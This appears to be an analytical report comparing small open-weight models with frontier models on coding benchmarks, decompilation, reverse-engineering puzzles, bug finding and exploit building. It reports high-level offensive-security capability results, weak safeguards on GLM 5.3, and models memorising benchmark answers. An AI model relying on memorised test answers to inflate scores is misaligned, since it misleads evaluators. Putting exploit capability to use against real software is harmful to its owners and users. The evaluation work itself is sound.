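HumanEval, an older test of writing short Python functions, no longer separates strong models from weak ones. *InCoder-32B* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 93.3 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 2024, and 93.9 for DeepSeek V3.2, a 671-billion-parameter model about a year newer. The same two models scored 4.5 and 46.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that this test requires a model to keep revising its plan as it sees the output of its commands.

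METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. This measure would suit a forecast about agents left to work overnight, but METR doesn't appear to have published a time horizon for any open model near 32 billion parameters. The open models it has tested include Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

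### Two years of small coding models

The table gives single-attempt scores in percent. Alibaba's figures come from its Qwen3.6-27B announcement and the fuller results table copied in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 3bit*.

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | Under 10 | 4.5 | Song and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
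| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 2025 | 51.9 | 23.8 | Yang and colleagues |
| KAT-Dev (32B) | 2025 | 62.4 | 10.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| CWM (32B) | September 2025 | 53.9 | Not reported | Meta |
| SERA-32B | January 2026 | 54.2 | Not reported | Shen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | February 2026 | 75.0 | 41.6 | Alibaba |
| InCoder-32B | March 2026 | 74.8 | 22.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 52.0 | 42.9 | Alibaba |
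| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 73.4 | 51.5 | Alibaba |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 77.2 | 59.3 | Alibaba |

Alibaba presented Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as a match for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then six months old. The claim was plausible for short exercises but not for work on whole projects, where even GPT-4o's lowest published SWE-bench score was more than twice Qwen's.

In *CWM*, the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a model on line-by-line execution traces of more than 120 million Python functions, so that it could learn how each line changes the program's variables. The team also trained it on three million runs in which an agent tried to repair software. The model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt at each, averaged over four runs.

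The score rose to 65.8% with extra computing. For each problem, the model wrote 16 candidate patches and 40 new tests. The team kept the candidates that passed the most existing tests, ran them on the best of the new tests, and submitted the top performer. Submitting the most common patch instead gave 58.4%. At least one of 40 attempts was correct on 80.4% of the problems, so the model often produced a correct patch but could not identify it.

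The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reached the same level four months later with SERA-32B. Ai2's *Open Coding Agents* reports that training took 40 GPU days or fewer on two data-centre graphics cards, which Shen and colleagues price at about $2,000. They avoided the expensive step of running tests on every training example. Instead, a larger model changed some code, described the change, then tried to reproduce it from the description alone. If enough lines matched, the run became training data.

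Ai2 said its model beat earlier open models of similar size. On Hacker News, ahmadyan objected that the comparison left out Meta's CWM, which scored 54% in one attempt and 65% with extra computing. Ethan Shen replied that the team had wanted to compare single attempts. On that basis the two models are tied, since a difference of 0.3 points on 500 problems is too small to separate them. Comparing CWM's 65% with the 54% for Ai2's model would misleadingly make CWM look far better.

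The biggest jump came in early 2026, when scores in this class rose from the mid-50s and low 60s to the mid-70s, though not every new model scored that high. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists Mistral's 24B Devstral Small 2 at 68 and the 31B GLM-4.7-Flash at 59.2. It lists Qwen3.5-27B at 72.4, almost three points below Alibaba's figure.

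InCoder-32B's high score on one coding test did not carry over to another. It scored 74.8 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above DeepSeek V3.2's 73.1, but scored less than half as much as DeepSeek V3.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Gemma 4 31B trails InCoder-32B by 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but leads it by 20 on Terminal-Bench. Different testers produced the two models' scores, but differences in settings alone are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

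A month after InCoder-32B, *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026) reported on a version trained to reason before answering. This version's score on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 49.1 to 77.1, but its score on Spider, a test of writing database queries, fell from 79.7 to 66.7. Contest scores are a poor guide to model size, since VibeThinker, with 3 billion parameters, reached 80.2.

### Which frontier models they matched

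Each of these small models equalled an older frontier model on at least one test:

| Small model | Frontier model | Test | Small model's score | Frontier model's score | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Short coding exercises | Alibaba claimed a match | | 6 |
| CWM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Terminal-Bench, first version | 26.3 | 25.3 | 6 |
| InCoder-32B | GPT-5, August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.8 | 74.9 | 7 |
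| Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | 57.1 | 9 |

Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 (80.9), so it was five to eight months behind. These delays are similar to those on general indices. They are also based on the most favourable matches available, because the table compares each small model on a test where it did well. For example, CWM scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on Terminal-Bench, but only 35.1 on Aider Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, where OpenAI's o3-pro scored 84.9.

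### Faults in the test

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

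Some of the tests were too narrow. In one problem, the model must make a diagram-drawing program use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too broad and checked for features that weren't in the description.

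About 16% of the test's problems (82 of 500) are faulty, more than the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives as its earlier estimate. If no model could solve any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Opus 4.5 would then have solved 97% of the other 418 problems and Qwen3.6-27B 92%. Qwen3.6-27B would have failed on more than twice as many of them, although the published scores differ by less than four points.

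Models solve some faulty problems, probably because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and exact fix of one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

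OpenAI didn't test any model near 32 billion parameters for contamination, so it is unclear whether contamination raises the scores of large or small models more. Large models memorize more of their training data, but developers of small models may train harder for well-known tests. Meta removed every SWE-bench project from the agent runs used to train CWM. This may be one reason CWM scores lower than later models, though newer training methods are at least as likely an explanation.

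### Differences between harnesses

CWM solved 53.9% of the problems in Meta's own harness. When Meta ran it in other teams' harnesses, it solved 37.6% in Mini-SWE-Agent and between 36.0% and 42.6% in OpenHands, depending on how many steps it was allowed. It also dropped to 42.1% in Meta's harness when it could use only typed commands and not the file-editing tools. A small model run in a different harness may lose a quarter or more of its advertised score.

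Frontier models can also score lower when tested in a different harness. In February 2026 the maintainers of SWE-bench ran current models in one simple harness with the same instructions, and Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, as Willison reported. That is four points below its score in Alibaba's table and just below the 77.2% that Qwen3.6-27B got in Alibaba's own harness, so a careless comparison would put the 27B model ahead. Epoch AI, which now labels the test "flawed", upgraded its harness in the same month, and scores rose significantly with no change to the models.

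A test harness can understate a model's ability on HumanEval. InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060* reports that Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 61% on consumer graphics cards, compared with the 93.9% that Yang and colleagues list for it. In two thirds of its failures, the model had written correct code and then added an explanation, which the harness tried to run as part of the program. Counting those answers as correct would raise the score to about 87%.

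Scores also depend on how much text a model can take in at once. SERA-32B scored 49.5% with a 32,000-token context and 54.2% with a 64,000-token one. Alibaba Cloud gave Qwen3.6-27B a 200,000-token context, more than the 128,000 tokens that fit in an RTX 5090's memory alongside the model.

### Harder and newer tests

Alibaba's August 2026 model card for Qwen3.8-27B replaces SWE-bench Verified with several harder tests. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* gives frontier scores from the same month. DeepSWE 1.1 here is a programming test, not the DeepSWE model in the training experiments. In NL2Repo-Bench, a model must write a whole project from a description.

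| Test | Qwen3.6-27B, April | Qwen3.8-27B, August | Best frontier score, August | Gap in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 15.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 61.7 | 80.0 (Claude Fable 5) | 18.3 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 36.2 | 42.3 | 69.4 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 27.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30.8 |

The 27B model improved on all four tests in four months, and its DeepSWE score more than tripled. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.7-Max had scored only 21.6 on DeepSWE. Small models can therefore improve quickly on hard tests too, but the gap to the frontier is still 16 to 31 points, several times the gap on SWE-bench Verified in April. Meta's similarly sized Muse Glimmer-30B scored 51.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 51.2 on SWE-bench Pro.

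The model card also shows Qwen3.8-27B ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, 61.7 to 53.4, but this comparison is misleading. Alibaba corrected faulty problems and reran the other models on the corrected version, but used the officially reported score for Opus 4.6. In April, Alibaba had given the older Opus 4.5 a score of 57.1 on corrected problems, so the 53.4 probably understates what Opus 4.6 would get. The match with Opus 4.5 is better supported, because Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.5 in both April and August even though the harness changed.

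Opus 4.6 leads the small model 78.2 to 73.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 47.6 to 42.3 on NL2Repo-Bench. The small model leads 79.0 to 63.8 on Alibaba's unpublished in-house test. Outsiders can't check that result, and developers tend to build such tests around the work they train their models for.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is itself running out of room at the top. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares models on this version and on the harder Terminal-Bench 4:

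| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8 | 27.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 21.5 |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5 | 7.6 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra score within two points of each other on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Astra scores almost three times as high on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition gives no result for a model near 32 billion parameters. The closest comparison is its own SWE-1.7, which beats Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and trails it on DeepSWE. If Qwen3.8-27B performs like SWE-1.7, it would score below 10 on Terminal-Bench 4, which would be consistent with its 6% on the command-line test in the latest Artificial Analysis index.

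This is a problem for the sample forecast at the start, which used Terminal-Bench 2.1. Alibaba's 27B models gained 2.4 points a month on that test from April to August. At that pace, a 27B model would pass SWE-2's score of 92.8 in spring 2027, well before the deadline, although gains usually slow near the top of a scale. The forecast could easily come true while small models remain far behind on Terminal-Bench 4, which is harder and a better measure of the ability of late-2026 frontier models.

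Results on specialised coding are very uneven. Yang and colleagues trained InCoder-32B for industrial code, such as chip designs and the software inside machines. On a test of chip modules, it got 62.7% right at the first attempt, against 33.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 500 problems in programming a common microcontroller, it scored 35.2%, against 79.0% for Sonnet and 90.2% for GLM-5. In almost half of its failures on these problems, it called library functions that did not exist or got their types wrong. This fits the idea that small models lack rarely mentioned facts. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored only 17.8% on the same problems.

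### What users report

Georgi Gerganov, who created the widely used llama.cpp software for running models at home, wrote in June 2026 that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). He ran it in a minimal harness on an Apple desktop or an RTX 5090 and called it "very capable". He gave it "small mundane tasks" in maintaining his projects, "nothing really impressive". Gerganov is an expert who can quickly spot a bad patch, and he may be more patient with such models than most people because his own software makes them usable.

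Other users find that the 27B model needs much closer supervision than a frontier model. Some see this as an advantage, because they have to keep understanding their own code while the model does the tedious parts. For them, a small model can be good enough without matching a frontier model. Reports like these can't show how often the model fails, since users soon learn which tasks not to give it. They suggest it is useful for supervised work well before it could work unsupervised overnight.

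On the Hugging Face discussion page for Qwen3.8-27B, one user accused Alibaba of tuning the model for benchmarks and pointed out that it now reasons for a very long time by default, which raises both scores and waiting times. Another replied that the comparison with Opus 4.6 was fair because Opus had also run at its maximum effort. Qwen3.8-27B leads Opus 4.6 on LiveCodeBench by 90.3 to 88.8, so a third user was wrong to claim that it wins only on Alibaba's own tests.

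The complaint about waiting times is more justified for people with slow machines. Alibaba allowed Qwen3.6-27B three hours per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its successor ran at 11 tokens a second on the Dell desktop. At that speed, a model can write about 119,000 tokens in three hours, and fewer once the machine has spent time reading files and running programs. Alibaba's model card warns that turning the reasoning down can make long tasks take longer overall, because it can lead to more failures and retries.

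## Reverse-engineering and bug-finding tests of open-weight models

All the coding tests so far involve reading or writing source code. A forecast about reverse engineering needs other evidence, and much of what people cite covers different tasks. The old machine tool with its unreadable settings file can illustrate these tasks.

Reverse engineering includes decompiling the tool, which recovers its code, usually in the programming language C, and explaining how the program works, such as working out that one loop scrambles the settings. Someone who has the source code can also search it for a flaw, such as a missing check that lets a malformed settings file crash the program. Building an exploit means turning that flaw into a way to control the program. A model may be able to find and exploit flaws in source code without being able to understand a compiled file. Most well-known claims about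 small open models and hacking are about source code, so they are only indirect evidence for a reverse-engineering forecast.

### How testers score recovered code

To test decompilation, researchers compile functions whose source code they have and ask the model to write C code from the compiled version. The model's code will almost never match the original text, so the researchers check whether it compiles and whether it gives the right outputs for a set of test inputs. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) calls this second measure the re-executability rate. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted 53 measures in 22 papers, and re-executability was the most common check of behaviour.

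Decompiled code can pass a few tests without behaving like the original. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) gives the example of `decode6`, a harmless function that converts an item's number into a position on a grid. It fills the grid in vertical bands. On a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the first two bands are six columns wide and the last is four.

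To place item 100, the function subtracts the 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 cells in the first two bands, which leaves 4. Counting from zero, cell 4 of a four-column band starts its second row. The correct answer is column 12, row 6, because the function numbers rows from 7 down to 0.

SK2Decompile, a system trained for decompilation, produced a version that uses one variable for both widths. When the code reaches the last band, the variable changes from 6 to 4, so the first two bands are also treated as four columns wide. The code subtracts 64 instead of 96, leaving 36, and puts the item in column 8, row −2, which is off the grid.

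The function came with ten tests, none of which reached the last band, so the faulty version passed them all. Liu and colleagues then used fuzzing, in which software generates large numbers of varied inputs, and compared the faulty version with the original on 100 of those inputs. The two agreed on 70. A version by LLM4Decompile, another trained model, also passed the ten tests but agreed with the original on only 66. The versions by Ghidra and Hex-Rays, two conventional decompilers that follow fixed rules, agreed with it on all 100.

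This was an unusually bad case. Across the standard test sets, 4.9% of the recovered functions that passed every supplied test behaved differently on the new inputs. Published scores for short functions are therefore too high, but usually only slightly.

### Decompilation at around 32 billion parameters

LLM4Decompile, from 2024, was one of the first language models built for decompilation. Its developers trained DeepSeek-Coder, an open-weight programming model, to write C in a single pass. One version reads raw processor instructions, and another cleans up Ghidra's output.

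Kohli and colleagues compared both with newer methods on 500 C functions. They compiled each one for nine types of processor at five optimisation settings, with and without the original names, which gave 45,000 samples. In the table, code "fits" if it compiles and the rest of the program can call it correctly.

| Method | Model | Code fits | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile, from raw instructions | Its own | 14% | 5% |
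| DeGPT | Gemma 4 31B | 30% | 25% |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra's output | Its own | 42% | 26% |
| SK2Decompile | Its own | 53% | 33% |
| FidelityGPT | Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 35% |
| Agent4Decompile | Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 58% |

The average puts LLM4Decompile at a disadvantage because its developers trained it only for the processors in ordinary PCs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the version that uses Ghidra passed 61% of functions from the same public collection. But Ghidra alone passed 58%, so the model added little.

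The harnesses DeGPT, FidelityGPT and Agent4Decompile all ran the same unmodified 31B model, but the share of functions that passed ranged from 25% to 58% depending on the harness. That 33-point gap is much larger than the eight points that separated harnesses on command-line tasks. Agent4Decompile sends code back for repair when it fails to compile or run, and the other two don't. A likely reason for the larger gap is that a compiler's error messages show a small model exactly what to fix.

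Scores were lower when the compiler had heavily optimised the code, and on processors common in small devices. Results were much worse for languages other than C. Special training might help with those languages, but there is little evidence for this. In *LLMs as Idiomatic Decompilers* (2026), a 4B model trained on Dart, a language for phone apps, produced code that compiled for 27 of 34 functions within five attempts. The same model without that training did so for 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

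Kohli and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1 to translate their functions into other languages, but they didn't ask it to decompile any. The study therefore has no frontier score to compare with Gemma's 58% and can't be used to calculate a lag.

Liu and colleagues' results allow a comparison with a larger open model. The researchers tested 291 functions from real software libraries on GitHub and counted a match only if the recovered code agreed with the original on every generated input.

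| System | Model's total parameters | Compiles | Matches the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays alone | No model | 81% | 78% |
| Ghidra alone | No model | 75% | 74% |
| GLM 5.2, tidying Hex-Rays' output | 744B | 80% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, tidying Ghidra's output | 35B | 74% | 69% |
| LLM4Decompile, tidying Ghidra's output | Not given | 90% | 62% |
| GLM 5.2, from raw instructions | 744B | 41% | 28% |

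The 35B Qwen model came within two points of a model with about 21 times as many parameters. Running in DeGPT made this easier, because DeGPT makes only light edits and so has few chances to break anything. Both models made the code less faithful than the conventional decompiler's output. LLM4Decompile raised the share of code that compiled by 15 points but lowered the share that matched by 12.

A language model can make decompiled code easier to read by replacing a placeholder such as `uVar1` with a meaningful name. But it tends to invent plausible details where a conventional decompiler marks something as unknown, which leaves the analyst with no sign that anything is missing. On the GitHub functions, recovered code with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original 53% of the time, compared with 20% for code without one.

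These changes can also hide security flaws. In 25 of 287 functions with a known vulnerability, the crash that revealed it no longer happened in LLM4Decompile's version, so an analyst testing the recovered code could have concluded that it was safe. This never happened with Ghidra alone or with the 35B model, which made light edits.

### Working out what a program does

An explanation is harder to score than recovered code because no compiler can check it, so researchers mostly use puzzles instead. The model gets a small program that accepts only a certain password or key, and finding one that works is good evidence that the model understood the check.

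*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) generated 12 such puzzles from templates and gave each model five minutes and three answers per puzzle. GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Moonshot's Kimi K2 solved five. Of the six harder puzzles, they solved five, two and one, respectively.

With so few puzzles, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus could be luck. Kimi's result is the only one for an open-weight model, and it is a poor guide to how far open-weight models now trail the frontier because that version dates from July 2025. David and Gervais tested no model near 32 billion parameters. Each puzzle has only 17 to 54 lines of source code. On eight puzzles that hobbyists had published, no model solved more than three, even though solutions to some may be online.

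*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles from two public collections to find where they get stuck. It scored eight stages of each attempt, from identifying the file type to producing the answer. Software checked the mechanical stages, and another language model judged whether the tested model had understood the program. On hard puzzles, the models usually recovered the program's structure but failed to work out what the program did. Few of these attempts succeeded with a larger budget or more reasoning effort.

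This is a bad sign for small models, because many of their coding gains came from longer reasoning and repeated attempts. Those methods may help less with compiled programs if success is limited by understanding. This is uncertain because Benkraouda and colleagues tested no open-weight models. They also found that larger, newer and more expensive models were not reliably better, so small models might still do well.

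Contamination affects these puzzles as it does coding tests. Models could give the answers to some puzzles in one collection, picoCTF, after reading only the description. The researchers found little sign of this in the other collection. When they changed the names or wording, the models still solved most of the puzzles they had solved before, so the models were not relying on memory alone.

### Finding flaws in source code

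After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites this claim as evidence that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos. But AISLE knew where the flaws were, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding one among millions of lines of code. As a security company, AISLE also benefits if customers believe they don't need a restricted frontier model.

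Joe Cooper ran a fairer test, described in *Will It Mythos?* (2026) on the blog *I've done some things*. Cooper collected nine bugs that Mythos had found and restored each project's code to the version before the fix. Cooper told each model which file to examine but not what to look for, and let it read the rest of the project. All nine fixes were probably too recent to be in the models' training data.

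The mixture-of-experts version of Google's Gemma 4, which Cooper ran locally, found four of the nine bugs and raised no false alarms. GPT-5.5 did equally well, and Google's leading commercial models did worse. One of the bugs Gemma found was a hard one that only Claude Opus had found before.

Gemma had an advantage, though, because its server kept crashing and it got several attempts at some bugs, while the other models got one attempt at each. A model with a 25% chance of finding any given bug in one attempt would find an average of 2.25 of the nine with one attempt at each and 3.9 with two. Even with only one attempt per bug, a score of four out of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%. Cooper warned that the results prove nothing and planned to repeat the test with several attempts for every model.

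The choice of bugs favours Mythos, because the set contains only bugs that it found. The harness seems to have mattered little. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, while most models had only basic tools. But Cooper had also tried the non-Claude models in full coding agents, and none did better.

Pointing the model at the right file also hides the problem of false alarms. An auditor can run a model on every file in a project, as Cooper notes, but most of those files will be sound. Suppose five of 2,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a model finds four of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the sound files. The auditor then has to check 64 reports to find four flaws. If the false-alarm rate is 0.3%, the auditor has to check only ten. All nine of Cooper's files contained a bug, so Gemma's perfect record on them is little evidence of how often it would flag sound code.

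Cisco claims that its much smaller Antares models beat Google's Gemini and GPT-class models. The company released versions with 350 million and 1 billion parameters and held back one with 3 billion, according to *Cisco's tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini* (Constantin, 2026). Antares starts from a description of a known vulnerability and searches the project for the code responsible. This helps a company check whether a published flaw affects its own software, but it leaves out the hardest part of discovery, which is noticing that something is wrong. Cisco sells security products and reported the comparison itself. The result shows at most that a very small model can do well on a narrow search task.

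It is unclear how far ahead frontier models are at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found no test of finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. In May, reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, after some of the organisations gained access to Mythos. But spending on the search also rose sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, so cheaper models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools.

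Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in discovery comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. In the example with 2,000 files, that would save the auditor a lot of work even if both models found the same four flaws.

### Building exploits

The frontier's lead is much clearer in building exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests, most of which measure this ability, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months (90% interval 3 to 13 months) ahead of the trend since early 2025.

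Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (22 July 2026) stated that open-weight models had not yet reached the level of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. It cited estimates by AISI and the security company Irregular that placed GLM 5.2 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were released four to seven months earlier than GLM 5.2. The frontier models had broken from the earlier trend, so Epoch AI didn't predict how long open models would take to catch up.

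Less than four weeks later, Z.ai launched GLM 5.3. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) and jyn give the model's scores on two public tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the results of Anthropic's own tests.

| Test | GLM 5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, average progress | 54.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5%; GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
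| ExploitBench, complete exploits (Anthropic's test) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
| Exploits for other open-source projects (Anthropic's test) | 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% of tasks |

The CyberGym result is weaker evidence of parity than it looks. The model gets a description of an old vulnerability and succeeds if it makes the program crash, which is well short of a usable exploit. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague and suspects that the best models have effectively reached the test's ceiling.

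ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It divides the work into 16 steps, from partial access to full control, and averages the share of steps completed. GLM 5.3's score of 54.4% therefore includes credit for incomplete exploits. In Anthropic's test, it completed an exploit in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

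An open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview, which dates from April, in a little over four months. But frontier models kept improving, as GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench score shows.

Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM, stresses how weak GLM's safeguards are in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders broadly agree with the company about GLM's cyber capabilities, however. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM 5.3 the most capable open-weight model in this field. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

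ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai's own field trials turned up 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, but university researchers and several security companies took part, so the count doesn't separate the model's work from theirs.

These tests don't show what a 32B model can do. GLM 5.3 is far larger, and even for the reduced version, GLM 5.3-flash, jyn has in mind a computer with 256 GB of memory, eight times as much as an RTX 5090. jyn's one-year forecast relies partly on these scores, but jyn had none for the flash version and assumed it would do about as well or slightly worse. The tests also use open-source programs, so they are indirect evidence about reverse engineering.

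### A search through closed Windows code

One recent trial combined reverse engineering with bug finding. In *To the Frontier and Back Again* (2026), McIntosh, a security researcher with more than 15 years of experience, describes a search for unknown flaws in a Windows service whose source code is not public. The post is dated 7 December 2026, but McIntosh first described the search at a conference in September.

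McIntosh began with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which identified the first flaw 76 minutes after the first request. It spent about an hour preparing its tools and only 13 minutes reading decompiled code. McIntosh later found a second flaw with it. Other researchers had independently reported both flaws, and Microsoft has since fixed them.

In the same search with open-weight models, GLM found a flaw without help, most of the others needed some help, and most built a working demonstration. Unlike the source-code tests, this is direct evidence that open models can analyse compiled commercial software.

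McIntosh's test is weaker evidence for the 32B forecasts. GLM's flagship models are far too large for one graphics card, so the best support for small models would have to come from the models that needed a hint. When giving those hints, McIntosh already knew that the flaw existed and roughly what it looked like. Even a small hint from someone who knows the answer can save a model most of the search, and nobody could give that hint in a search for a new flaw. McIntosh also works for Umbriel, a company that combines AI with security research, and has an interest in showing that such searches work.

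### What could settle a reverse-engineering forecast

No accepted test can currently show whether a 32-billion-parameter model matches frontier models at reverse engineering. *REBENCH* (2026), which offers compiled versions of 96 software projects for testing models, says the field lacks a standard benchmark. The tests published since measure different things, and few include both a model near 32 billion parameters and a frontier model.

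The comparison by Liu and colleagues is the most careful check of decompilation, but it would be a poor target for a forecast. On the GitHub functions, a model that returned Ghidra's output unchanged would match the original 74% of the time and beat GLM 5.2, so a 32B model could equal a frontier model without doing any decompilation itself. A fair rule for judging the forecast would also have to reward readability, and researchers don't agree on how to measure that.

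David and Gervais' puzzles are a better starting point. The original program checks each answer, so the results are hard to dispute, and the templates can produce puzzles that no model has seen. But GPT-5.5 has already solved 11 of the 12, so the current set can barely measure today's frontier models. The test would need a few hundred longer and harder puzzles.

A tester could generate those puzzles now, record the scores of the best current models, and keep the puzzles private until the forecast's deadline. Waiting until then to test both models would be risky because the closed model may no longer be available. Each attempt should be limited by tokens rather than minutes. The 27B model runs at 11 tokens a second on the Dell desktop, so it can generate only about 3,300 tokens in five minutes, and a time limit would partly measure the hardware.

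Even then, the result would cover only programs with a password or key to find. The machine tool's owner wants to know what an unfamiliar program does and how its files work, and those questions may have no single answer to check. Benkraouda and colleagues used a language model to judge understanding and compared its judgments with a human expert's. A forecast about this kind of work would need a similar method, or enough money to pay experienced analysts to grade the explanations.

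## How earlier forecasts turned out

No published forecast about small models and reverse engineering has reached its deadline. Deadlines have passed for a few forecasts about coding by models that run on one machine, and for several about open-weight models of any size. Forecasts of frontier models' progress in coding are a useful comparison because most of the forecasters named a test and a number.

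### Opus 4.5 on a workstation card

In his talk, Osman recalled predicting in a viral December 2025 post that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, then a few weeks old, would run at home on a single RTX PRO 6000. He said this "happened by March".

The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, three times as much as an RTX 5090. At 4 bits per parameter, it can hold a model with well over 100 billion parameters, so matching Opus 4.5 on this card was an easier target than matching it at 32B. Osman didn't name a benchmark in the talk, so the obvious check is to compare the coding scores of a model that fitted on the card in March with those of Opus 4.5.

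Qwen3.5-27B, from February, is a fair choice. Artificial Analysis gave it the same index score as the 122-billion-parameter model in its series, which would also fit on the card. Alibaba Cloud published its coding scores next to those of Opus:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 | 75.0 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.1 | 51.2 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.5 | 69.3 | 8.2 |
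| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3 | 41.6 | 17.7 |

Opus led on all four tests, even though Alibaba had an incentive to present its own model well. LLM Stats' *Claude Opus 4.5 vs Qwen3.5-27B Comparison* (17 March 2026) also shows Opus ahead on every test the two models shared, including two outside programming.

Osman's prediction was good, but he declared it correct too early. Small models matched Opus 4.5 on some tests soon afterwards. The next 27B model equalled it on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in April 2026, five months after Opus 4.5 came out, and that model's successor passed Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro in August, nine months after the release. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single consumer GPU would put a match with Opus 4.5 between May and November 2026.

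He may also have had everyday use in mind, which benchmarks measure badly. Alex Ellis, who runs a small software business and owns the same card, wrote in a June blog post that it had paid for itself within two or three months. But Ellis didn't trust Qwen to work unsupervised, because it got stuck in endless loops and hallucinated, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card.

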